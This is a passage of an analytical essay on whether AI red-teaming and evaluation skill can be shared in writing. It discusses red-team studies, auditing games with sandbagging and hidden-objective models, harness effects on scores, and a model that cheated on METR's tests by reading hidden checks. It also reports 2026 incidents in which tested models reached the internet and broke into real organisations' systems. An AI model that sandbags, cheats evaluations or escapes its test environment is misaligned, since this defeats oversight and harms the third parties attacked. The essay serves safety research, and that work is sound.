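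On this view, the amount of tacit knowledge in a field depends on the effort needed to share it and on the number of readers. An expert has to write a manual only once, but has to receive every visitor separately. When a handful of groups wanted to measure the Q of sapphire, a week's visit was probably less work than writing a manual that covered every thread and clamp. If fifty laboratories had wanted to measure it, writing the manual would have been less work. The history of the TEA laser fits this view reasonably well, since the article with scale drawings and part numbers appeared only after many groups had taken an interest.

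Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) argued in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* that Cowan and colleagues had neglected the difference between knowing facts about the world and having a skill. They also objected that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character, and that most useful knowledge is a mixture of tacit and codified. They denied that codification is always progress.

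The sapphire case supports the first two objections. The Moscow physicists thought the fat worth mentioning, and they also published the short suspension. The Glasgow group was already using a laboratory grease called apiezon before Checkhov's visits led it to use lard. Readers had known for years from print that grease matters, but they had not learned from it how to apply the grease. Cowan and colleagues could answer that a longer account with measured quantities would have worked. Nobody wrote one, so the case doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that the last part of a skill takes far more effort to write down than the first.

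The third objection could easily apply to safety testing. If a company turned its red-teamers' experience into a checklist, new testers might stop at the end of the list, even though attackers would go on to try other things.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that redrawing the boundary of what people can codify has limited practical use. This seems too harsh for anyone deciding how to spread safety practice. A company's best tester may not have a month to write a manual when a model is about to ship, but a foundation or a government could pay for that month. Some supposedly tacit knowledge might then turn out to have been unwritten only for lack of money.

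### What companies keep to themselves

Paying for knowledge to be written up does not help when whoever holds it would rather keep it private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a participant in an AI safety research programme, collects accounts from current and former staff of three leading Western developers, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The staff agree that some safety research stays inside the companies.

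Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Current and former staff disagreed about why. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on the gravest risks does come out, while Steven Adler, a former employee, remembered pushback on several projects that drew attention to those risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, but that it did not publish everything.

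These accounts are few and second-hand, but they are enough to establish that the unpublished work exists. They do not show how much of it concerns testing. The post's author is confident that the work exists but much less sure why it goes unpublished, and thinks that lack of time and modest results probably explain most of it. Some of the other possible motives are commercial. A company may want to be the only developer that customers regard as safe, or may prefer not to publicise a safeguard that it finds too expensive to use. The post cites a 2025 study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, whose interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies a competitive advantage. There are also good reasons not to publish, since publishing a working attack on a released model makes it available to people who want to misuse the model.

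Hardly any of this is tacit in Polanyi's sense. The researchers who did the work could write it up, and many presumably have for their colleagues. A company that changed its mind about sharing could send a rival the document the same afternoon, but it could not send the feel for a greased thread.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell knowledge that cannot be written down from knowledge that a company chooses not to publish. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that the boundary between tacit and explicit is ambiguous and that people use this strategically, for instance in labour conflicts or to protect a profession's autonomy. A company that says nobody can put its testing skill into words may be right, but the claim also gives it an excuse not to publish. One way to check would be to ask how the company trains new testers. If they start by reading an internal manual,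 the company has already put at least some of the skill into words.

Secrecy probably hampers Chinese developers more than Western ones. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the post's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help companies in the same city. The author doubts that breakthroughs reach China this way. If so, a Chinese lab may lack knowledge that its rivals in California picked up in conversation, and skill may not explain the whole difference between them.

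### Four questions about anything missing

Collins's 2010 division puts guarded secrets and innocent oversights in the same category, though they need different treatment. The following four questions sort each omission by what someone would have to do about it. It makes sense to ask them in this order.

1. Does anyone know it? The early laser builders had short leads because they copied lasers that had short leads. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge at all, since nobody was paying attention to the length. The remedy is research, in which somebody changes one thing at a time until it is clear what matters. A visitor may pick up the right habit in the meantime, along with several useless ones.

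2. Will they tell? If the holders refuse for commercial reasons, they need a different incentive, such as a legal duty to disclose or an agreement to share in confidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement of the latter sort in March 2025 through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It covers threats and vulnerabilities but, as far as the public description goes, not the techniques for dealing with them. Where the information is dangerous, the holders should restrict it to people they have reason to trust.

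3. Can they write it? Many experts could and simply haven't, and what they need is time, money or an editor who asks naive questions. If an expert has honestly tried and failed, the learner has to watch her work.

4. Could a reader use it? *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) argues that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom and at what time. The sentence about pork fat was perfectly explicit to its authors, and it told a newcomer very little about what to do with his hands. A reader in that position needs training and practice on the same equipment. He does not necessarily need the original expert, as the Glasgow physicist showed when he took the technique to Stanford.

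Papers could report how many attempts failed before an attack on a model succeeded. The testers know the number, it fits in a sentence, and a reader can use it to decide when to give up. Unless the company finds the number embarrassing, it is missing only because nobody thought to include it or chose to do so. A tester may also sense that a model is about to stop refusing, and she may be unable to explain in writing how she can tell. Only if she can't does a lab have reason to send someone to sit beside her.

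## Red-teaming skill and how a learner can tell it has arrived

In a red-team exercise, the team chooses which threats to test, makes its first attempts, follows up those that partly work, judges whether the model's responses are harmful, and decides when to stop. Some of the knowledge this takes is easy to write down and some has yet to be discovered, so the four questions about missing knowledge have different answers at each stage.

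Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse the collections of prompts that red teams try on language models. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the findings apply better to universities than to companies. The interviewers accepted that watching people work might have uncovered more tacit knowledge, but they wanted to hear people's reasons. Interviews capture only what people can say, so the study will have understated any know-how that red-teamers can't put into words.

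### Choosing threats and making the first attempts

Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through a space of possible prompts too large for anybody to cover, and thought a good team finds many successful attacks of different kinds. The other two, who had a background in language processing, treated it as detecting inappropriate content, such as hate speech, and scored it against labels fixed beforehand. Two engineers told to red-team a model could therefore do different jobs without noticing. A team could tell a newcomer in one sentence which job it has in mind, but colleagues with the same training have little reason to say it.

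The choice of threats is often just as easy to write down. Ten of the practitioners reused other people's collections and so adopted the makers' ideas of what counts as harm. One of the ten selected mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another practitioner, who built a collection about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A lab in Shanghai that downloaded this collection would get the American selection, and could extend it sensibly only if the makers had explained what they left out.

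Identifying a threat that nobody on the team has thought of is harder. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming began as a way of challenging a plan's assumptions but in AI has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. They want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field to take part alongside the engineers, and the questioning to start when someone first proposes a system. None of the 22 practitioners reported working with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming. If a team of programmers has overlooked a chemical threat, programmers from another lab may well have overlooked it too, so the team needs a chemist.

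Once the team has chosen a threat, somebody has to tell the testers what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and the rest used software. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. Some never defined harm, while others set out several categories with criteria for each. Some organisers published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Where testers met in person, the organisers may also have answered questions on the spot, which a final report would not show.

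Feffer and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They had a language model adapt the texts from five real exercises to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. More attacks succeeded when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer.

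The result about detail is the firmest because the researchers varied detail directly. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which are too few to separate the effects of these features. A language model may also react to instructions differently from a person. Still, if instructions alone change how much a team finds, some of what looks like skill may be the effect of a page of instructions, which anyone could send to another lab. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions because they think nobody can interpret the results without them.

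### Following up and judging

When an attempt partly works, the tester has to decide what to change. This stage is the most like Polanyi's example of medical diagnosis, but most of the practitioners skipped it. Only three of the 22 followed a conversation over several turns, as real users do, while the rest tested models with single messages. One practitioner described reading samples of the output to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving" before adjusting the method, which is about as close as the interviews come to knowledge that its holder can't state.

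A full transcript would show a reader everything the tester tried, but not the alternatives she considered and dropped. She could add a commentary explaining her reasons, which would probably be enough for many of her decisions. But companies also have the most reason to stay silent at this stage. In December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. In its summary of the discussion, CSET (2025) found it understandable that companies do not publish details of their testing, since they have proprietary data to protect and publishing would reveal how they look for weaknesses. Companies could still show each other annotated transcripts in confidence, and the testers would not necessarily have to meet.

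Outsiders may also lack the chance to practise. OpenAI banned one practitioner's laboratory from its API because the research involved generating harmful content, which broke the terms of use. A better paper would not have helped that laboratory, and a visit would have helped only if the host had let its members test a model.

Judging an answer is difficult even when everyone can see the transcript. Practitioners had encountered the problem of a model refusing a request and then partly granting it. They were also unsure whether an answer was harmful if the model complied but its dangerous-sounding instructions would not work. A researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country.

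Language adds a further difficulty. One practitioner described a model's answers when asked whether long use of a mobile phone would affect a person's eyesight. The English answer was alarming and sarcastic, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. To judge such answers, a tester has to know how users would take them. This looks like Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living among those who already have it. An explicit instruction to mark answers that are inappropriate in the user's culture would not help a stranger much. Western and Chinese testers could learn from each other, but a company that sells abroad could also hire local judges.

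For some harms, there may be no settled judgement to pass on. People at the CSET workshop acknowledged that red-teaming has no best practices yet. Eight of the 22 practitioners had people check some of their results, but most had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers. One pointed out that only a professional could say whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. A visitor who sat beside one team of testers would learn how that team decides borderline cases, but another team might decide them differently, and neither would have good grounds for calling the other unskilled.

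### Knowing when to stop

The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some ended after a fixed number of attempts, and others continued until the results stabilized.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. They work for Dreadnode, which runs an online platform where people practise attacking language models. Only about 2% of the attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved almost half of the puzzles they took on. Fourteen users solved the hardest puzzle, where the success rate was 0.03%, or roughly one attempt in 3,300. A team that made 300 independent attempts at that rate would have a more than 90% chance of failing every time, and might then wrongly report that the model was sound.

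Any red team could publish figures like these, as Collins wanted physicists to do with their failed runs. They help less with a new model, because nobody knows in advance how rarely attacks on it succeed.

### What software can take over

The leader of the Glasgow group thought his physicists had mainly learned patience from their Russian visitor, and patience can easily be automated. On Dreadnode's platform, users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation can't be credited with the whole difference, because users chose whether to automate, and people who can write a program to attack a model probably know more about attacks to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also sorted sessions partly by length, initially labelling any with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and any with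 ten or fewer as manual, so persistence helped put users in the more successful group.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* by having each of their 71 testers probe a shopping assistant both with and without AI programs that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The programs raised the average share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. With this help, testers also tried a wider range of attacks, although a suggestion sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

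The designers had left the final verdict to the human testers, who often accepted the program's assessments and drafts with few changes. Even if many of these assessments were right, a tester who usually agrees with the program gets little practice in judging for herself, and a lab that trained its staff this way might not notice when the program was wrong.

Few teams can do all the judging by hand. One practitioner ran a competition that produced more than two million interactions, too many for people to read. Language models can score them instead, but another practitioner found that a model acting as judge could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Teams that adopt such a judge also adopt its makers' definition of harm, often without examining it.

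People and software also tend to miss different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) describes effective inputs that automated methods find but human testers often miss, because no one would naturally write them. It also describes strategies that people invented and automated methods don't find on their own, some of which work on many models. Automated attackers often start from examples that people picked, so the makers of these tools have in effect packaged some human skill for others to download, much as Collins described with "turnkey" procedures. This is good evidence that the skill of probing can spread without personal contact, but much weaker evidence about choosing threats and judging harm.

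### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose a lab has the instructions, the software and the advice, and its red team now tests a model. If the team breaks the model, it has proof of its skill almost as good as the laser builders had when their beam made concrete smoke, since others can usually repeat the attack and see what happens. If the team finds nothing, it may be skilled and the model safe, or it may lack the skill to break a dangerous model, and its report could read the same either way.

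Collins called this kind of difficulty the experimenters' regress. Scientists normally tell whether someone has done a hard experiment well by checking that it gave the right result. When they disagree about what the right result is, they need a well-done experiment to find out, but to judge whether it was done well they need to know the right result. In a note on his 1975 paper *The Seven Sexes*, Collins explains that a scientist whose finding others fail to repeat can reply almost indefinitely that they did the experiment badly, because the only direct measure of experimental skill is getting the right result.

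The physicists who measured sapphire could escape this circle because a very high reading is hard to produce by accident, so anyone who got one had shown that the crystal was good and the experimenter was competent. A successful attack is similar evidence of a red team's competence, at least where people agree that the answer was harmful. But a developer about to release a model hopes for a clean result, which gives no such evidence. In CSET's summary, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there isn't one.

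Bringing in a second team doesn't necessarily help. If a company's testers find nothing in its model and a rival's testers find nothing either, the two reports are reassuring only if at least one of the teams is good, and readers can't tell that from the reports.

### What 300 failed attempts can establish

Simple statistics can put limits on part of this uncertainty. Let p be the chance that one attempt by a particular team succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because with any higher p a run of n failures would happen less than one time in twenty. For 300 attempts without a success, the bound is

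1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of its attempts would succeed. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

This 1% bound applies only to the team that did the testing. Suppose each of that team's attempts has a tenth of an expert's chance of success. Its 300 failures are then compatible with a success rate of about 10% for experts. At that rate, an expert would break the model within ten attempts about two times out of three (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The weaker team would need about 3,000 failed attempts to lower the bound for experts to 1%, and even that bound wouldn't cover kinds of attack the team would never think of.

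The attempts also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many prompts in well-known collections differ only superficially. If a team's 300 prompts are thirty variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team has really made only ten attempts, and the upper bound on its own success rate is 26%. If the team also has only a tenth of an expert's skill, its clean result sets no limit on an expert's success rate.

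When a red team finds no problems, that result means little unless you know how the team's skill compares with that of experts. The team can't work this out from the result, so someone has to measure the team's skill separately.

### Models with planted flaws

CSET suggests testing a model both with and without its safeguards to show how well they work. This would also provide a minimal check on the testers, because a team that can't get a harmful answer from the unprotected version is not ready to test the protected one. But a team could pass this check easily and still miss a subtle weakness.

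A stricter check is to plant a flaw in a model and ask a team to find it. The people who planted the flaw know what it is, so they can tell whether the team has missed it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit faults in the way its training rewarded it. Three teams found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Both studies test auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour, which overlaps with red-teaming but isn't quite the same. Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams and one flaw are too few to give a reliable success rate. The 2025 exercise also included no harmless models, so a team that suspected everything would not have been marked down.

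*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did include harmless models, run by the UK AI Security Institute with outside partners. One group prepared five models and tried to make them hard to tell apart. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability in tests. A second group of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, this group had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read their transcripts and examine their internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models, and it classified two correctly.

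Someone tossing a coin would have averaged two and a half. The investigators had close access to the models and had prepared most of their methods in advance, so their result is a warning against taking any team's skill for granted. But their opponents were trying to fool them, and flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. The game also showed that retraining the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the test restored their full performance. This retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart, but a lab could apply it to every model without knowing which ones needed it. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

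*AuditBench* has many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. They used an AI agent as the investigator because a human team cannot repeat an investigation once it knows the answer. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

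Some of the agent's failures resemble those of the laser builders who had the right information and still couldn't get a beam. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, the agent never used it. In another case, it read summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and it concluded that the model was just telling users what they wanted to hear. Having a good tool was not enough, but the agent did much better when the researchers built more of the work into the tool, so that the agent no longer had to think up varied prompts. The improved tool supplied part of what was missing, which counts against the second premise of the argument for contact.

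These tests have limits as measures of skill. Every *AuditBench* model has a planted behaviour, so the test never penalises an agent for suspecting a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge in more diffuse ways. If so, a team's score would overstate its skill. Scores based on only a few models are also imprecise. A team that found the flaws in all five models it tested would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that it finds more than about 55% of such flaws, since 0.05^(1/5) is about 0.55.

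Even so, a lab can take this kind of test without meeting anyone. Both groups of researchers have released their models, and *AuditBench* includes versions built on the Chinese model Qwen as well as the American model Llama. Human testers who have read the published answers can't test themselves on those models, but their colleagues could use the published methods to plant new flaws and keep the answers secret. A lab that scored badly would learn that its testers lacked something, though not necessarily what. If it couldn't work that out from the papers and software, it would have a good reason to visit a team that scored better.

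## Evaluation design and the details that decide a score

Another lab can run the same evaluation tasks and compare scores, which should make evaluations easier than red-teaming to learn from a paper. But two competent teams can get noticeably different results from the same questions and the same model. Evaluators have to choose the tasks, set up the model, mark its answers and decide what the marks mean, and a paper usually describes only some of these choices. A longer methods section could cover the rest, unless they are hard to put into words.

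### Choosing the tasks

Suppose a developer worries that its models will soon be able to do the work of software engineers. It can't measure this danger directly, so it picks proxy tasks. From August 2024, many developers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Tests the model can't see then check whether the fix works.

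A paper that uses a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified normally gives the benchmark's name and the share of problems the model solved. It rarely discusses individual problems. For SWE-bench Verified this seemed unnecessary, because OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it chose the final 500.

Many of the 500 problems were still faulty, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked that three had been fixed.

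That makes about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent limit on the models' ability may have come partly from the test. But models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a memorized detail from the project's release notes. The defects lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so nobody could correct an old score by adding a fixed amount.

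The problems and tests were public, and each defect takes a sentence or two to describe. But a visit to OpenAI in 2025 would not have helped another lab avoid the defects, because the people who made the benchmark didn't know about them either. The lesson is to check the problems that good models keep failing. Anyone can follow that advice after reading it, although OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to do so. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

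### Three institutes and one maths test

After choosing the tasks, testers have to get the model to show what it can do. Papers often report whether the testers gave the model worked examples or asked it to reason step by step. They are more likely to leave out smaller settings, such as the maximum response length or how the software extracts the final answer.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) shows how much these settings can matter. In the network's first joint test, government institutes from the US, Britain and Singapore all gave school maths problems to Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Each supplied eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two of them used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's.

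The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to the two kinds of small setting. For example, the software can mark a correct solution wrong if a length limit cuts the model off before it states its result. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction.

The institutes met weekly, and this direct contact worked. However, they solved the problem with code, logs and transcripts, which they could have emailed or published. The meetings may have mattered more because they led the institutes to compare results at all. Until then, Singapore had little reason to suspect that 89.9% was wrong, which is a case of mismatched salience. The institutes discussed registering their settings before future tests, which would deal with much of the problem in writing.

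They also ran a reading test that included questions with no answer in the text. The American institute got 82.7%, Singapore 77.5% and Britain 73.3%. This time the gap came from the prompts rather than a bug. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others had used basic ones. The American figure is the better measure of the most a model can do, though it may be a worse guide to how the model performs for someone who types a simple request.

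A paper can print the final instructions for a test, and another lab can copy them. It is less likely to report how many versions the testers rejected or why they stopped refining. Some of this is easy to report, but a lab that copies good instructions for one test may still be unable to write good ones for the next, so writing them may take skill that the printed text does not convey.

### Which settings matter?

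Authors could publish every setting, but readers would then face a long list without knowing which settings mattered. The network's third joint exercise suggests that even experienced testers might not know.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise to improve methods for testing AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act in several steps. The exercise involved bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. No Chinese institute took part, although some of the tests were in Mandarin.

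In the cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU testers ran two models on two sets of security puzzles, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. They agreed on a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Somewhat to their surprise, they found in a statistical analysis that most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made one model less successful but hardly affected the second, perhaps because the testers had limited the second model's randomness with two other settings.

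Doubling one model's text limit barely helped it solve the harder puzzles, because it used the text unproductively. A tester could also have wrongly concluded that the model needed a higher limit, since it reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at those puzzles.

The result covers only two models. Both did badly on the harder puzzles, which left little room for a poor setting to lower their scores. It still contrasts usefully with the sapphire measurements. The Russian visitor to Glasgow could predict which changes would spoil a reading, so his hosts had something to learn from him. If experienced AI testers can't yet predict which settings matter, visiting them won't convey that knowledge. The testers in this exercise gained some of it by experiment and put what they learned in a report.

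### Two harnesses, two scores

The harness can make a much larger difference than any of these settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8% in the official results. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff read some of the model's attempts and found two causes of the low score in the harness.

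The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

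ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published the results together in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations.

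These two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts, but that doesn't explain the gap. At the level that produced 99.9%, the Standard harness gave only 54.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result without it.

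This difference is hardly tacit, since the change takes one sentence to describe and ARC Prize has published its testing code. But somebody had to notice the cause first, and even OpenAI, which trained the model, didn't see it straight away. OpenAI says it had been surprised before by low scores that turned out to come from harnesses dropping a model's reasoning. It also says ARC Prize's published analysis of an earlier model's failures inspired it to look more closely. In this case, a written analysis helped OpenAI notice what earlier papers had left out.

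OpenAI doesn't show ARC Prize the reasoning that the adapter preserves, though that reasoning helped produce the higher score. Another lab can repeat the test and get a similar score without finding out what information was carried over from one move to the next.

The published details also don't determine which score to use. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. Someone estimating how dangerous a model could be should usually look at the higher score, since someone trying to misuse it would choose the harness that worked best. Readers also have to check that the scores they compare come from the same harness. The Next Web admits that it was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses.

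### Marking the answers

Papers usually state the marking rule but leave out the borderline cases that the markers argued about. The other part of the institutes' third exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, produced many such cases. The testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two language models judged the results, and people then marked the same results. The organisers kept the models' verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human markers, who could still refer to them. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

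Some disagreements came from an unclear rule. If an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human markers failed it because it had partly complied, while a judge might pass it because it had not finished. The judges' first instructions listed only ways to fail, and some acceptable results set off a failure flag. Seah and colleagues report that the institutes rewrote the instructions to define passing as well.

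The human markers also disagreed with one another. They were unsure whether an agent does harm if it sends someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some tended to force every case into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to call a case impossible to assess. Discussion resolved some of these disagreements, and the report recommends agreeing on the ambiguous tasks before marking starts.

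Such agreements can go into a marking guide, but no guide will cover every case, so a newcomer may still gain from working beside other markers. Both judges were generally more lenient than the human markers but stricter in Mandarin, and either the judges or the human markers could be the cause. A second group of Mandarin speakers could mark the same transcripts without visiting the first group.

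### How to count a cheat

Changing one marking rule can alter a result far more than a few disputed answers can. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, with length judged by how long a skilled person would take. The model often cheated. In some attempts it exploited a weakness in the test to reveal hidden checks on its work, and in one it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer.

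METR published the result of counting the cheating in each of three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A made-up case shows how one set of transcripts can lead to such different answers. Suppose a model attempts a twelve-hour task ten times, solving it honestly four times, failing honestly three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 57% if the testers leave them out (four out of seven) and 70% if they count as successes. The estimate depends on the task length at which success falls to half, and this task is past that length under the first rule but not under the other two. In METR's actual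 evaluation, excluding the cheats left no data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement.

The rule is again easy to write down, but it is harder to say what counts as cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. A model that reads a hidden answer has clearly cheated. Other cases may depend on what the task's designers expected, which they may never have spelled out because no earlier model had tried anything similar.

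Under the standard rule, a cheat that METR fails to detect counts as a success, so the estimate of 11.3 hours depends partly on how well METR spots cheats. A list of known tricks would help another lab but would not cover new ones, and spotting those may take someone with experience reading transcripts. Labs could test for this skill by hiding known cheats among ordinary transcripts, much as they can test a red team by planting flaws for it to find.

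OpenAI put some of the know-how needed to run Sol in writing. It gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding harness. The guide may have been incomplete, but OpenAI evidently thought it could explain a good part of the work on paper.

### Reading transcripts

In most of these cases, testers found the problem by reading the model's transcripts, and they would not have found it from the score alone. Papers may print excerpts but seldom include full transcripts.

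Readers may not be able to tell from a score which model answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps sent it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who wanted Fable 5's own score had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had done. A footnote would have been enough to explain this to readers who saw only the percentage.

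No one can read everything a large evaluation produces. In 2026, several developers failed to notice that models meant to attack simulated targets in security tests had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems.

### Was it one fault?

The disclosures appear to stem from a single fault that spread through a common supplier, but this needs checking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. Meta then blamed one of its own incidents on a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Shepparton News reported that a spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. By 7 August, Semafor's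 *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) counted OpenAI as a third developer with such a case. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google later confirmed cases from a test Irregular ran in May.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to one issue in one scenario. A fictional company's name happened to match a real website, and internet access was on when it should have been off, so some models attacked the real site. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular also attributes Google's cases to this issue.

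Irregular's claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three. Irregular's post concentrates on the first, and its explanation may not cover the other two. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. Several developers were fairly clearly exposed to a fault in Irregular's environment, but the claim that everything came from one scenario rests mainly on Irregular's word.

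In OpenAI's other incident that summer, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that they escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. This failure differed from the Irregular cases, where the models already had a route to the internet.

### What contact did not reveal

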